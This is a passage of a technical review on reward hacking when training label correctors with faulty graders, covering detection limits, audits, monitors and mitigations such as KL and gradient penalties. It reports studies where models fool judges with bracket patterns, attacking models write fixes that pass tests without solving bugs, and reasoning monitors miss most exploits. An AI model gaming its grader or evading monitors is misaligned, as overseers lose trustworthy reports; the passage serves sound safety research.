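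*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined a method for automatically grading the steps of a solution. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the correct final answer. A wrong step therefore passes if the model later corrects itself, and a right step fails if the model makes a mistake in every continuation. With eight continuations, a wrong step from which the model recovers one time in five would still pass 83% of the time. The automatic labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps.

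An agent can exploit what such a model learns. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an agent trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its solutions were reworded, so much of the gain had come from style rather than logic. The same process reward model had withstood gradient attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to search for inputs it overrates. In another study they cite, using a process reward model to score whole solutions cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%.

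## How can the failure be detected?

A corrector may earn its reward from errors that the grader accepts. Detecting this generally requires outside knowledge of which outputs are correct, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves. The reinforcement learning log is generally not enough by itself, even though it records every item, output, reward and change to the model's weights.

### Why the training log is not enough

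The paper's Proposition 4.1 compares two imaginary worlds with the same grader, which accepts only correct outputs in one world but also accepts some wrong ones in the other. The same training program runs in both worlds with the same random choices, so both runs begin with the same model, first item and output. The reward depends only on the item and the output, so the reward and the resulting update are also the same. Every later step is identical for the same reasons.

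Because the two logs match, a monitor that reads only the log must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it either gives a false alarm in the first world or misses the errors in the second. A monitor that makes random choices does no better, because its chance of detecting the errors equals its chance of a false alarm. Training for longer doesn't help, and neither does recording more detail, since the model's weights, probabilities and gradients are also the same in both worlds.

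Proposition 4.2 covers a monitor that already knows the grader accepts some errors and tries to find them. For any division of the accepted outputs into right and wrong ones, swapping the two groups gives a second division with the same log. Both divisions contain errors, so knowing that errors exist doesn't help the monitor choose between them. Any verdict on a particular accepted output is right under one division and wrong under the other, so under at least one of them the monitor has at least a 50% chance of being wrong.

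Proposition 4.3 applies the same swap to attempts to correct training from the log alone. A successful correction makes accepted errors rarer without making correct outputs rarer. After the swap, the outputs that should have become rarer are the ones that must not, so no single update can succeed both before and after the swap. This applies to the usual KL penalty, which depends only on the model and its starting point.

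All three results rule out a monitor that is guaranteed to work whatever the right answers are, but a monitor may still work on a particular task. The argument also requires both worlds to be possible, so it fails if some outside fact excludes one of them. For example, a grader might accept "husky" for a photograph on one pass and "wolf" for the same photograph on another. Anyone who knows that each photograph has only one right label can conclude that the grader has accepted an error, though not which label was wrong. Someone who knows what a husky looks like could work that out too by looking at the photograph in the log, using knowledge that isn't in the log.

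### Feeding the grader wrong answers

Looking for wrong answers that the grader accepts takes the least effort before training, when the grader can be tested by itself. Software engineers test programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them many odd or malformed inputs to see what breaks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to programs that compute rewards. Ray generates answers of known kinds, most of them wrong, and gives each one to two checkers, one with a deliberate bug and one stricter. An answer that the buggy checker accepts and the stricter one rejects is an error that training could reinforce.

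The buggy maths checker took the first number in the text and accepted 83% of the wrong answers. A checker for commands to other software looked only for the required fields and accepted 87%. A checker for programs accepted 56%, partly because it ran too few tests. The strict versions accepted none of the same cases. Ray planted the bugs, so these rates aren't estimates of how often real checkers fail.

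Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One maths checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A second maths checker accepted none of the 60 and all 40 right answers, though it could read only 76 of the 100 texts, compared with 90 for the first. A checker for structured data accepted none of 80 wrong cases, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A grader that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of wrong answers, so the test also needs right answers, preferably in several formats.

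Adding checks one at a time shows where the errors come from. The buggy maths checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, rejecting contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.

Label correction suits this kind of test because the wrong answers are easy to list. With ten classes, every photograph with a trusted label has nine wrong labels, so 200 photographs provide 1,800 wrong answers. The test will expose a blind spot about huskies if the photographs include some huskies. Written critiques are harder to test because someone has to think of ways a critique can be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues' audit, which measured selection error on prepared explanations, was a test of this kind.

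### Searching for what the grader overrates

A learned grader may make mistakes that nobody thinks to test for, and an older method searches for them automatically. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on a user's ratings, then had a program construct imaginary behaviour that the model would score as highly as possible. The user rated this behaviour too. If the user disliked something that the reward model scored highly, the researchers had found an error that the model accepted before any agent could exploit it, and they added the new rating to the model's training data.

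The program also constructed three other kinds of example: behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, behaviour unlike anything seen before, and behaviour on which several reward models disagreed. A search for the highest predicted reward can reveal a mistake that all the models share, which a search for disagreement would miss, but only if someone who knows the right answer checks the result.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without falling into a trap. It started far from the trap during training, so ratings of its actual movements contained almost no information about the trap. Reward models trained on those ratings wrongly scored movement beyond the goal as good, and agents using them never completed the task when they later started near the trap. A reward model trained on ratings of imaginary behaviour rarely scored a bad position as good, and its agent never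 entered the trap. The experiment used all four kinds of example, so the improvement can't be attributed to the search for high scores alone. The ratings also came from a program that knew the true reward, rather than from a person.

Reddy and colleagues had to decide how realistic the imaginary behaviour should be. Unrealistic examples worked best in the square, where the agent would later face unfamiliar positions, but examples that followed the game's normal dynamics worked best in a car-racing game. With photographs, an unrestricted search could produce coloured noise that the grader confidently scores as a wolf, and noise has no true label to check that score against. A label corrector can't alter the photographs, so it makes more sense to search only the real photographs and their possible labels, and to check the pairs that the grader scores highest.

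### How many wrong programs do tests accept?

Two studies from 2026 measured errors accepted by hand-written tests that programmers use as rewards. These tests may fail in different ways from a learned grader.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* audited the weak tests before training models on them. The model to be trained wrote 16 programs for each task, and the audit measured what share of the programs that passed the task's original tests (about three per task) failed a larger set of extra tests (about 105 per task).

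This measurement predicted on which tasks training would reward errors. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's score in the audit and its share of rewarded errors during training was 0.80, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The correlations for two other models were 0.81 and 0.70.

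But the audit didn't predict how much harm these errors would do. Training on the weak tests lowered accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points, and the study's upper limit for the true loss was 0.75 points. One likely reason is that the model was already making these errors before training. A developer can use an audit like this to find which items need better grading, but not to predict whether a corrector will learn to exploit the items whose grading isn't improved.

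The second study, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), used 49 real bug reports from open-source software, each with a set of tests and a known correct fix. An attacking model wrote fixes meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each fix that passed the tests alongside the correct one and counted it as wrong if the two behaved differently on some input.

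| Attacking model | Tasks whose tests accept a wrong fix | Tasks where the difference affects a case described in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |

Both rows used the same tests, so the measured share of tasks with exploitable tests depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the tests. An audit with a weak attacker can therefore underestimate what a stronger corrector will find. The last column is a stricter measure, because some differences in behaviour don't matter to users of the software.

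Without the known fix, the audit would have counted some correct fixes as successful attacks. The weaker attacker passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them the fix it offered as wrong was actually correct. When Rajan hid the known fix from the stronger attacker, 31% of the fixes that passed the tests matched the known fix, because the shortest way to pass a test is often to solve the problem. In label correction, the trusted label serves the same purpose as the known fix. If an attacking model proposes labels that the grader accepts, someone still has to check that they are wrong.

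### Counting fixes and breaks

Once training starts, the most direct check is to track the corrector's fix rate and break rate on items with trusted labels that are not used in the reward. The same labels can be reused to score every later output for those items, so repeating the check takes almost no extra work after the initial labelling.

Suppose the developers test the first two correctors in the running example, whose break rates are 0.05 and 0.15, on 500 randomly chosen examples with trusted labels. The first raises accuracy by 6 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the gain is clear. The second lowers accuracy by 2 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. The developers would need about 2,200 trusted labels to reduce the second standard error to 1 point.

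The rates show the problem sooner than accuracy does. About 400 of the 500 labels start out right, so the standard errors of break rates of 5% and 15% are 1.1 and 1.8 points. A rise from 5% to 15% is therefore easy to detect, even while its effect on overall accuracy is unclear.

A corrector with a low overall break rate can still have a high break rate on one class. If 4% of the photographs show huskies, a sample of 500 contains about 20. A corrector that changes all 20 to "wolf" and breaks nothing else has an overall break rate of 5%, which looks harmless, but its break rate on huskies is 100%. Calculating the break rate for each class would reveal this, but only with enough trusted labels per class. With 100 equally common classes, 500 trusted labels provide only five per class.

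### How many audits are enough?

Sometimes it is impossible to prepare trusted labels in advance, for example because a critic writes free text. Developers can then audit a random sample of the outputs that the grader accepted. If a share q of accepted outputs are wrong, the probability that n independent audits find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one, the number of audits must satisfy

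n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q).

| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When the share of errors, q, is small, about 3/q audits are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one, so errors that are ten times rarer take about ten times as many audits to find. If 59 audits find nothing, an error rate above 5% is unlikely, but a rate of 1% would produce the same result more than half the time. For three tasks in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an audit of only one to four programs per task found no accepted errors, but more than half of the rewarded programs on each task later turned out to fail the extra tests. Even four clean programs out of four are compatible with a true error rate of 60%.

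Finding one error is easier than showing that errors are becoming more common, which would distinguish a growing exploit from a stable problem. An auditor would need roughly 430 audits at each of two points in training to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%.

Developers may need fewer audits to find a corrector's errors if they sample only the labels it changed. Suppose the grader accepts 800 of a corrector's labels, including 200 that the corrector changed, and that the 40 huskies now labelled "wolf" are among those 200. At least 5% of all the accepted labels are then wrong, but at least 20% of the changed ones are. A 95% chance of finding an error takes up to 59 audits when sampling from all 800 labels, but at most 14 when sampling only from the changed ones. Sampling only changed labels misses the labeller's own errors that the corrector left in place,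 so developers who want to know the overall quality of the labels still need to audit some unchanged ones.

The auditors' verdicts can also be wrong. In the leaky-tests study, the author reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that failed the extra tests, because some of those tests were faulty. Under the first set of written rules, 68.8% of the programs counted as truly wrong, but this fell to 59.9% and then 47.6% as the rules improved. Rajan had a similar problem with data that had already trained an open coding agent. Among 873 fixes that had passed their tests but differed from the known fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. No person checked the cases, but one model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be truly wrong. Adding a second reviewer's verdicts makes the figure 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either verdict is enough.

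### Sudden changes in behaviour

Regular checks matter because the true reward can drop without much warning. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and epidemic management. For five of these rewards, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

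In one traffic simulation, the agents controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the proxy reward was high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge smoothly, but agents above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast and left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. Results from the smaller agents did not predict this. The correlation between the two rewards would not have been a reliable warning either, since it stayed positive in most of the settings where hacking occurred. These sudden changes in behaviour appeared mainly between separately trained agents of different sizes, so they are weaker evidence about sudden changes within one training run.

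Pan and colleagues proposed detecting such changes by comparing a new agent with a trusted one that people had checked and found acceptable, though not outstanding. The detector measures how differently the two agents would act in the same situations and flags the new agent if the difference is large. The human check provides outside information that the training log lacks.

Three versions of the detector were tested on five tasks. Each version's score was the probability that it rated a problematic agent as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every version scored below 60% on at least one task. The individual scores are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 agents, but no version was reliable on all five tasks.

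For a corrector, the trusted agent could be an early version whose fixes and breaks people have checked. If the current corrector behaves very differently from that version, that would be a good reason to audit it more. The difference alone wouldn't be evidence of reward hacking, because a corrector's behavior also changes when it learns to fix more errors.

### Reading the model's internal activity

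Other monitors use the model's internal activity. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained two versions of each of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of answers that exploit the way they are scored. As each version wrote its answers, the researchers recorded its internal activity. They simplified these recordings with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activity using a few features at a time, and trained a small classifier to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's output over the whole answer and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

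The researchers then tested the monitor on versions it had not seen, which had trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. They compared its flags with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a monitor catches every bad answer and raises no false alarms. The scores for two of the mixtures and for the version trained only on exploiting answers were:

| Share of training examples that exploit the scoring | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
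|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor avoids the limit on training logs because it learned from known examples of reward hacking, but its reliance on those examples is also its main weakness. The models learned to reward hack through supervised learning on examples, not reinforcement learning against a faulty grader, and GPT-4o's verdicts are not trusted labels. A corrector that has learned to label huskies as wolves might have internal activations similar to those of a corrector that works properly. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* offers no evidence on that kind of error.

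Simpler monitors may be enough for known kinds of hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that probes based on the difference between a model's average activity in two sets of examples can easily flag such hacking. Those probes monitored models that had finished training. If a monitor's outputs also affect training, its earlier test results may no longer apply. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

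### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read it for signs of reward hacking. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model then does. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on tasks whose rewards were designed to conflict with the instructions, and trained comparison models with rewards that matched the instructions. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty rewards. The training never rewarded the models for hiding anything from the monitor, so a faulty reward was enough to make the reasoning a poor source of warnings.

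This matters for correctors because developers would be most likely to rely on written reasoning when they have few trusted labels. Reasoning that mentions an exploit gives developers something to investigate, but reasoning that mentions only the stated task is weak evidence that the correction is right. Developers can estimate how often such corrections are wrong by auditing a random sample of the outputs that the monitor passed.

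## What limits the damage?

A better reward formula stops a corrector from exploiting the formula, and keeping the grader's weights separate stops the corrector from altering its own grader. Neither measure helps when a fixed grader accepts certain wrong labels. In that case, developers can limit how far training moves the corrector towards those labels, adjust the reward for the grader's known error rates, or pay for trusted labels to use in training. The first two options cost less, but only trusted labels add information about which accepted outputs are wrong.

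### What a KL penalty does to a blind spot

If training were exact and each item had its own adjustable probabilities, the best policy under a KL penalty would have a simple form. With R for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty, the new probability of each output is proportional to

starting probability × e^(R/β).

The probabilities of two outputs with the same reward grow by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Li, Pandey and Chen use this as the baseline for their multiplication experiments. If right answers to a question start out nine times as common as accepted errors, they stay so for every β. Training then only moves probability from rejected outputs to accepted ones, so accuracy can't fall as long as the grader accepts every right answer. Real training departs from this baseline in both directions, because items share weights and developers often make the penalty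 very small or leave it out.

A blind spot removes the protection, because the grader rejects the right label as well as accepting a wrong one. Suppose a corrector starts out labelling a certain husky correctly 90% of the time and as a wolf 10% of the time, and the grader accepts only "wolf". On another photograph the grader is right, and the corrector starts out finding the correct label 30% of the time. The formula gives these results:

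| Penalty weight β | Husky labelled "wolf" | Other photograph labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 23% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 98% |

A strong penalty limits the damage on the husky photograph, but it also limits the improvement on the other photograph. At β = 1, training raises overall accuracy unless photographs like the husky are more than 1.8 times as common as photographs like the other one. At β = 0.2, that threshold is 0.8 times. The penalty depends on how unusual a label is for the starting model, not on whether it is right, so choosing β well requires some idea of how large the blind spot is.

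Staying close to the starting model does not always prevent reward hacking either. A model can exploit a heavy-tailed reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes another failure, which occurs in preference optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons between answers. An answer that appears in only one comparison may win it by luck. Under the usual model of such comparisons, an answer whose true reward is lower by 1 still wins 27% of the time. The paper constructs an example with three possible answers, in which the best one makes up more than half of the data. About 10% of the time, a single lucky comparison makes the trained model lose more than 0.15 in true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Four methods fail in this way, and three of them include a term meant to keep the model near its starting point. The example assumes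 that the comparisons did not come from the starting model. Staying close to that model therefore gives little protection if the grader learned from different outputs.

### Penalising where the agent ends up

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, replaces the usual penalty on changes in the agent's actions with one on changes in its *occupancy*, which is how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. In their example, an agent that doses insulin gains proxy reward by spending less on it. Each dose may be only slightly smaller than the starting policy's, so a penalty on actions stays low, but the small differences add up and push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a corrector that labels each item once, but they differ for one like RLNLC, which goes over a dataset 25 times, so that early changes affect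 later ones.

They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio of its new frequency to its old one. The χ² divergence is the average squared ratio under the starting policy, minus 1. If the grader's training data came from the starting policy, the divergence equals C² − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient from Tang and colleagues' bound.

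This change matters most for rare outputs. In the heavy-tail example, the KL divergence shrinks almost to zero as the corrector chooses rarer and more heavily overrated outputs. The χ² divergence for the same policies stays at about 1, so the corrector can't make this penalty disappear.

Their main theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the starting policy. With all gains measured in standard deviations under that policy,

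true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

If r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward must also have risen as long as χ² is below 2.8. If r is 0.5, the same guarantee requires χ² to be below 1.3.

The table compares the penalties in four of their five test settings, using the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
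|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic management | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Training without a penalty was disastrous in every task. The χ² penalty on occupancy did best, by a wide margin for insulin but a narrow one for the chatbot, where occupancy and actions coincide. These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each case. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which can't be measured without some trusted labels.

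The theorem also describes an average over all items. A blind spot covering 4% of the photographs barely lowers r, so the guarantee can hold even if the corrector labels every husky a wolf. The penalty is as large for a rare label that is right as for one that is wrong. If the starting policy never changes any label, any correction makes the χ² divergence infinite, so the corrector needs a starting policy that already attempts corrections.

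### Preferring rewards that survive small changes

Many exploits stop working when the answer changes slightly. For example, a judge model may give full marks to a wrong answer because of an odd pattern of brackets, but not if the pattern is a little different. A right answer usually stays right when its wording changes a little. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) use this difference to steer training away from exploits without keeping the model close to its starting point, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

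One method subtracts a multiple of ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the average proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights. The gradient is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot, so the penalty favours regions where the reward is flat. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and calculates it again. In one experiment, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

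Researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two graders. One was a program that compared answers with the answer key. The other was a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters, which could see the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5.

| Model and grader | Before training (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, program | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
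| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, program | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

In the last row, training without a penalty destroyed an ability the model already had. The smaller model filled its answers with brackets and web-page tags that fooled the judge. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and beat the KL penalty in every row. Even with it, the models trained by the judge finished 8 and 15 points behind those trained by the program, so some of the harm from the worse grader remained.

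Gradient regularisation relies on exploits being sharp and real successes being flat. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a flat region where the proxy reward is wrong, although they did not observe this and know of no such reward. A blind spot about a whole class seems a likely candidate. If the blind spot is huskies, the answer "wolf" earns the reward on every husky, even when the photograph or the model's weights change. Moya, Thornley and Lin report a case in a small simulated task with a neural network. Accepted errors became more common under gradient regularisation, as they did in ordinary training.

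### Several graders instead of one

Averaging the scores of several graders also makes exploits harder. Suppose each grader's score has one error that all the graders share and another of its own, each with a variance of 1. The total variance of the error is 2 for a single grader, 1.25 for the average of four, and 1.01 for the average of a hundred, because averaging reduces the separate errors but not the shared one.

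In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking compared with single models. The ensembles worked better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, than when only the final training differed. But some exploits worked on every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) interprets the early evidence, including experiments by Coste and colleagues, in the same way. It adds that a shared error is harmless if it raises the scores of all answers to an item equally, since the same answer still scores highest, but that an agent can exploit a shared error that favours particular answers, because averaging doesn't remove it.

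As the same paper notes, the correlation between each pair of graders' errors doesn't determine how often all the graders fail together. For example, if three graders are each wrong on half of the items and no two graders' errors are correlated, the share of items on which all three are wrong can be anything from zero to a quarter.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of models as evaluators to train a language model on GSM8K problems. The reward was based on their evaluations of its answers, without an answer key. It rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while true accuracy fell, as had also happened with one evaluator. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators scored highly, much as in Zhou's experiment with three judges.

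Ensembles help most when the graders in them fail for unrelated reasons. Three networks trained on the same noisy labels are likely to miss the same errors the labeller missed. A program that checks rules, a model trained on other data and a person would be less likely to all miss the same ones.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a grader's mistakes are random and their rates are known, a simple calculation removes their effect on the average reward. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The observed reward R is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, so it averages 1 − m for right answers and f for wrong ones. A corrected reward of the form xR + y should average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones:

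x(1 − m) + y = 1 and x·f + y = 0.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x = 1/(1 − f − m), and the second then gives y = −f/(1 − f − m). The corrected reward is therefore

(R − f) / (1 − f − m).

If 10% of wrong answers are accepted (f = 0.1) and 20% of right answers are rejected (m = 0.2), the reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 for acceptance and −0.1/0.7 = −0.143 for rejection. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and wrong answers receive an average of 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

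*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) adapted this correction to reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where it handles noisy labels. In five Atari games with artificially corrupted rewards, it raised average scores by 84.6% when the error rate was 10% and by 80.8% when it was 30%. However, the correction makes the reward noisier. The denominator 1 − f − m is the quantity J in the theory of Rad and colleagues, and the upper bound on the number of samples needed grows as 1/J². Compared with perfect rewards, the bound is about twice as high when J is 0.7 and a hundred times as high when J is 0.1. When J is 0, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and no correction exists.

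*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models. GRPO is a common training method that samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. These steps cancel any constant added to the rewards and any factor that multiplies them. The corrected reward differs from the original only by a constant and a factor, so plain GRPO gives the same update with or without the correction. The researchers therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that noiseless rewards would have had. They also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division.

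To estimate f and m, they set aside 20% of the GSM8K training questions, about 1,500, and altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions to make them wrong. They then counted how often existing reward models misjudged the correct solutions and how often they misjudged the wrong ones.

| Task, trained model and grader | f | m | Accuracy without correction (%) | Accuracy with correction (%) |
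|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B | 0.216 | 0.324 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Maths, Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Programming, Qwen3-0.6B, Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

These results come from Dr. GRPO, and the largest gains are 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in programming. Some of the gain may come simply from weakening the KL penalty relative to the reward. With one pair of error rates for all questions, the correction multiplies every update from the reward by 1/(1 − f − m), which is about 1.7 for AceMath, but leaves the penalty unchanged. The results also seem to vary a good deal between runs. In a test with plain GRPO, one version corrected the reward but kept the usual division. By the researchers'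 own argument, the correction should then have no effect, yet accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without it for one reward model and 0.8 points higher for another.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) tried the correction on agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing. A model that reads images judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Sumyk and Kosovan used a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate this model's error rates separately for each operating system, and they trained a separate agent for each system.

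| Test | Before training (%) | Uncorrected reward (%) | Corrected reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 |

On average, the correction added 5.1 points to the gain from training, but it added only 1.6 when a single agent learned all three systems. Sumyk and Kosovan point out that the error rates may drift as the agent improves and reaches screens that the calibration tasks did not include, and that the evaluator also has blind spots.

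### Why the correction misses a blind spot

The calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance f of passing. In a blind spot, a particular wrong answer passes every time. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong labels overall but always accepts "wolf" for a husky. On husky photographs the local value of f is 1, so the corrector earns 1.286 each time it writes "wolf", instead of the average of zero that the correction is meant to produce. The right label, which the grader rejects, earns −0.143. The correction widens the difference between the two rewards from 1 to 1.43, which strengthens the incentive to exploit the blind spot relative to a fixed KL penalty.

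Local error rates would solve the problem in some cases. In a dataset containing only huskies and wolves, both f and m equal 1 on the husky photographs, and the corrected reward becomes (R − 1)/(1 − 1 − 1) = 1 − R, which correctly reverses the grader's verdict. But to measure those rates, someone has to know which photographs show huskies and have trusted labels for them, which would already reveal the blind spot. If the grader instead accepts both labels for a husky, f is 1 and m is 0, so the denominator is zero and the correct label can't be recovered from the grader's verdicts.

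The way f is measured can also hide the problem. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong solutions by altering numbers, whereas a trained agent produces the wrong answers that its grader accepts. Wang, Liu and Li avoid the need for trusted labels by observing the reward for the same action many times and treating the pattern as an estimate of the truth. This works for random errors, but a grader that wrongly accepts "wolf" every time would look perfectly reliable.

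### Turning audits into a correction

Since the training log alone can't guarantee fewer accepted errors, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes a remedy that uses audits, called projected audit correction. Each update works as follows:

1. Audit some of the outputs that the grader accepted.
2. Use the ones that turn out to be wrong to calculate h, the direction in which a change to the model's weights would raise the probability of accepted errors fastest.
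3. Calculate g, the direction in which the grader's reward rises fastest, and remove from h the part that lies along g. What remains is h⊥ = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)·g.
4. Change the weights in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Subtracting h instead of h⊥ would also make accepted errors rarer, but it could make correct outputs rarer too, because the two often depend on the same weights. The projection in step 3 prevents this because h⊥ is at right angles to g, so subtracting it leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged for a small enough step. Every accepted output is either correct or an accepted error, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must go to correct outputs.

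The earlier example with three separate outputs shows the effect. Accuracy was falling at one starting point, where 20% of outputs were correct, 70% were accepted errors and 10% were rejected. The table gives rates of change from that point.

| Correction strength λ | Acceptance | Accepted errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0134 | +0.0182 | −0.0048 |
| 0.2 | +0.0134 | +0.0094 | +0.0040 |
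| 1 | +0.0134 | −0.0257 | +0.0391 |

Theorem 5.1 states the general condition. Accepted errors become rarer and correct outputs more common whenever

λ‖h⊥‖² > g·h.

The right side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase accepted errors. In the example, λ must exceed 0.41. A weaker correction can still raise accuracy, as in the middle row, but accepted errors continue to grow, though more slowly than before.

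The second part of the theorem limits the hacked share q, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, over a whole stretch of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt)·q(0) + (D/4λκ)·(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training pushes towards accepted errors, and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. As the influence of the initial share q(0) fades over time, the bound approaches D/4λκ. Doubling the correction strength λ halves this value if D and κ stay the same.

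The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model can produce and that the grader never rejects a correct output. A grader that calls every husky a wolf violates the second assumption, so the guarantee does not apply. Auditing every accepted output also takes a lot of work, but developers can audit a random sample and give each error they find more weight. If they check one accepted output in four, each error counts four times, which gives the right value of h on average. The estimate gets noisier as audits become rarer, and a single noisy update can go in the wrong direction.

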